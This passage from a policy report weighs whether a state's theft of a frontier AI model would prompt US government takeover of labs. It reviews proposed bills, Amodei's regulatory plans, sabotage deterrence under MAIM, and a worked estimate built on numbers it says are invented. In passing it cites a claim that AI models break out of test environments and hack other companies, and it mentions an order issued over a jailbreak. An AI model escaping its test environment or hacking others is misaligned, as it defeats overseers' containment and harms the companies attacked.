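The events of 2026 mostly fit this account, although Commerce withdrew its June order after 18 days, so control can loosen as well as tighten. The account is also hard to disprove, because if every reporting rule counts as a step toward soft nationalization, almost any regulation confirms it. Its prediction about ownership is easier to test. If the government bought or seized a lab soon after a theft, before trying clearances and security orders, that would be strong evidence against the account.

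Legal obstacles also make a takeover less likely. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do it. A president who wanted to seize an AI lab would face much less legal risk if a law authorized the seizure, and the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took. Congress could provide both the authority and the money, but that would take time.

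Some politicians want the government to own part of the labs for reasons other than theft. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the government take a 50 percent stake in large AI companies. Senior Trump administration officials held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, according to reports cited in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute opposes both ideas because it expects officials to start choosing which companies and technologies succeed once the government owns part of a lab.

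Government ownership of shares in AI labs would have a precedent, since the administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. But Sanders wants to share the wealth from AI, and a government can own many shares in a company without controlling its security. If the government did buy shares in the labs soon after a theft, it might have done so even without the theft.

### What lawmakers and labs have proposed

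Most of the proposals that would get priority after a theft concern safety, and three of them would let the government veto releases. The strongest is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. None of the sponsors mentions theft by a foreign state in the announcement.

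The draft bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the companies' own staff could use them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI, the federal office that tests models, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. By this report's definition, the government would therefore be taking over some research decisions as well as releases, even if no model had been stolen.

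The SAFE AI Act would require companies to report incidents. If the final text counts a theft as an incident, companies would find it harder to stay silent about one, as OpenAI did about its 2023 break-in. The evaluators could notice careless handling of the weights, but they would also have access to unreleased models, and a foreign agency could try to recruit them. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after passage, though the secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models. A halt would stop the American company from offering its model, but the thief could keep using the copy.

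Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organizations for testing. The White House has been moving toward independent testing without a law. A body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

| Proposal | What the government would gain | Takeover, by this report's definition? |
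|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside labs, power to block releases, limits on the pace of research | Yes, for releases and some research |
| MONITOR Act | Required approval before an advanced model's release | Yes, for releases |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Yes, for some releases |
| Amodei's November 2026 plan | Evaluators inside labs, power to block risky training | Yes, for some research |
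| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | An NSA guide to protecting AI systems | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Access to models and weights, options for further control | Yes, for releases by companies that don't comply |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for more regulation in stages. In a June 2026 essay, he called for mandatory tests for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's proposal that month also covered protecting model weights and the systems used for training. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal included fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, and that these fines would rise with repeated violations.

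In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. This wait would make security more important, because a thief with a copy of the model could start using it for research immediately, while the lab could not.

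A chief executive who asks for government power to block training will not resist every form of control after a theft, but his company, Anthropic, has been more cautious in its lobbying. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it already was.

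Proposals aimed directly at theft are milder. The bipartisan Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a "playbook" on weaknesses in AI systems, ways to detect threats, and plans for emergencies. Arnold calls this a critical first step but thinks it will work only if the FBI's counterintelligence division cooperates, because the FBI is responsible for catching spies in the United States. The playbook would help labs that want to improve their security and can afford to, but it would do nothing about labs that put speed first.

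Lohn wants mandatory security standards. He suggests limiting them to companies that can afford them, for instance by using the $500 million revenue threshold in California's AI law. He cites pipelines and railways as a precedent, since the Transportation Security Administration issued binding cybersecurity orders for both under Biden and Trump. Pipeline companies still run their own pipelines, so a security mandate can stop well short of a takeover.

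He also wants the NSA to share intelligence about threats and warn other labs when one is attacked. But he told Congress that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency that would do much of this work, was short of staff after layoffs and had uncertain leadership. If an emergency came before the government rebuilt that capacity, it might have to leave most of the work to the labs, whatever powers it claimed.

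### The bill that mentions nationalization

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29 of that year. The bill tells the Energy Department to draft options, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", for overseeing artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". It would not itself nationalize anything, and theft is not the trigger.

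The bill would require the following:

1. Within 90 days, the department sets up a program to test advanced AI systems, which the bill defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
2. Developers take part and hand over what the department asks for, which may include code, training data and model weights.
3. A developer that refuses may not release its system, and a violation costs at least $1 million a day.
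4. Within 360 days, the department sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and updates it at least once a year.
5. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

A theft could still matter under the bill. The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include those involving a risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary. China's use of a stolen model would fit that definition. The department could then cite the theft in its yearly plan, but Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a company.

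Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included a similar program in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that she released in March 2026. The Cairo Review quotes the nationalization phrase from her draft and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes the testing program and the ban on releasing untested systems but doesn't mention nationalization, which suggests that her office wasn't using the idea to promote the bill.

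The duty to hand over weights is more immediate than the study of nationalization, and it could make a theft more likely. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing but sets no security standard for the department's copies. The Foundation for American Innovation prefers to keep testing voluntary and leave it to CAISI, which already works with the labs. The department could reduce the risk of theft by testing models on the companies' own machines, which the bill seems to allow because it lets the department decide what to request.

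### Sabotaging the thief's project

The government could also try to disable the stolen copy. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence that AI strategists proposed in March 2025, treats sabotage as the main check on a rival's AI program. If one country seems about to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals can disrupt the project with methods ranging from hidden cyberattacks that spoil training to physical attacks on data centers. The theory's supporters compare this to nuclear deterrence and think fear of sabotage can discourage any country from trying to dominate the others.

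After a theft, sabotage has an advantage over a takeover because it acts on the country that has the stolen model. But it works better against training than against a finished copy. Training a successor takes months on thousands of chips that have to work together, and small errors can ruin the result. The stolen weights can be kept on a few disks in a vault, so an attack on one data center only delays the thief until another is ready. In *AI 2027*, the president's cyberattacks do little damage even to training.

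Some Chinese companies use American chips in other countries, a practice that the licensing rule of November 2026 already restricts. After a theft, Washington could slow China by enforcing the rule more tightly, which would limit how many copies of the stolen model China could run. This would be less dangerous than an attack on Chinese soil, which might lead to retaliation against American data centers.

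MAIM also gives officials a reason to hesitate over a takeover. If the US government merged the country's AI labs into one national project, China might see an attempt at domination and try to sabotage it, and a single project at a few sites would be easier to attack than several competing companies. A security order for all the labs would look more defensive than a merger. But a president who relied on secret sabotage would have little to show the public, and so might also want a visible measure at home.

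### A worked example with invented numbers

The chance that theft leads to a takeover is the product of four chances: that a state steals a frontier model, that officials detect the theft and identify who did it, that they judge it serious enough to justify an extraordinary response, and that they respond with a takeover. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works.

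| Step | Low numbers | High numbers | Cases that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft happens | 0.5 | 0.8 | No confirmed theft of a frontier model by a state; weak lab security |
| Detected and attributed | 0.6 | 0.8 | Ding, the Soviet cables, the W88 document |
| Judged grave enough | 0.5 | 0.8 | Satellites, distillation, Nvidia |
| Answered by takeover | 0.1 | 0.4 | All the cases in which a company lost something |
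| **All four** | **1.5%** | **About 20%** | |

The low numbers give 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.015, and the high ones give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2048. Someone who thinks each of the first three steps is quite likely can still estimate the chance of the whole sequence at about one in five.

A confirmed theft would settle the first two steps, so the chance of a takeover would depend only on the last two. That chance is 5 percent with the low numbers (0.5 × 0.1) and 32 percent with the high ones (0.8 × 0.4). Even with the high numbers, the labs would keep control about two times in three.

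Most of the difference between the two results comes from the last step, where the high number is four times the low one. Using 0.4 instead of 0.1 in the low column raises the total from 1.5 to 6 percent, and using 0.1 instead of 0.4 in the high column cuts it from about 20 to about 5 percent. Better evidence about how governments respond would therefore improve the forecast more than better evidence about hackers.

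The historical cases provide some of that evidence. In five of them, American companies lost technology to foreigners or were suspected of having lost it: the satellite affair, Ding's theft, the distillation dispute, the OpenAI bugging and the Nvidia affair. The government took over none of these companies. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb for small samples, adds one imaginary case with a takeover and one without, which gives a 1 in 7 chance of a takeover, or about 14 percent. Since officials did not treat all five cases as grave, this figure corresponds to the last two steps combined, and it falls between the two columns' figures of 5 and 32 percent. Five cases are too few to decide between the columns, and none of them involved a state known to have stolen a frontier model.

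The answer also depends on what counts as a takeover. An estimate of 0.4 may be too low if a temporary order restricting who may use a model counts, since Commerce issued one in June 2026 over a jailbreak. If only nationalization counts, 0.1 may be too high, since the government would have to reject every less drastic measure first. The steps also affect each other. A government with staff inside the labs would be more likely to detect a theft, but it would also have less control left to take.
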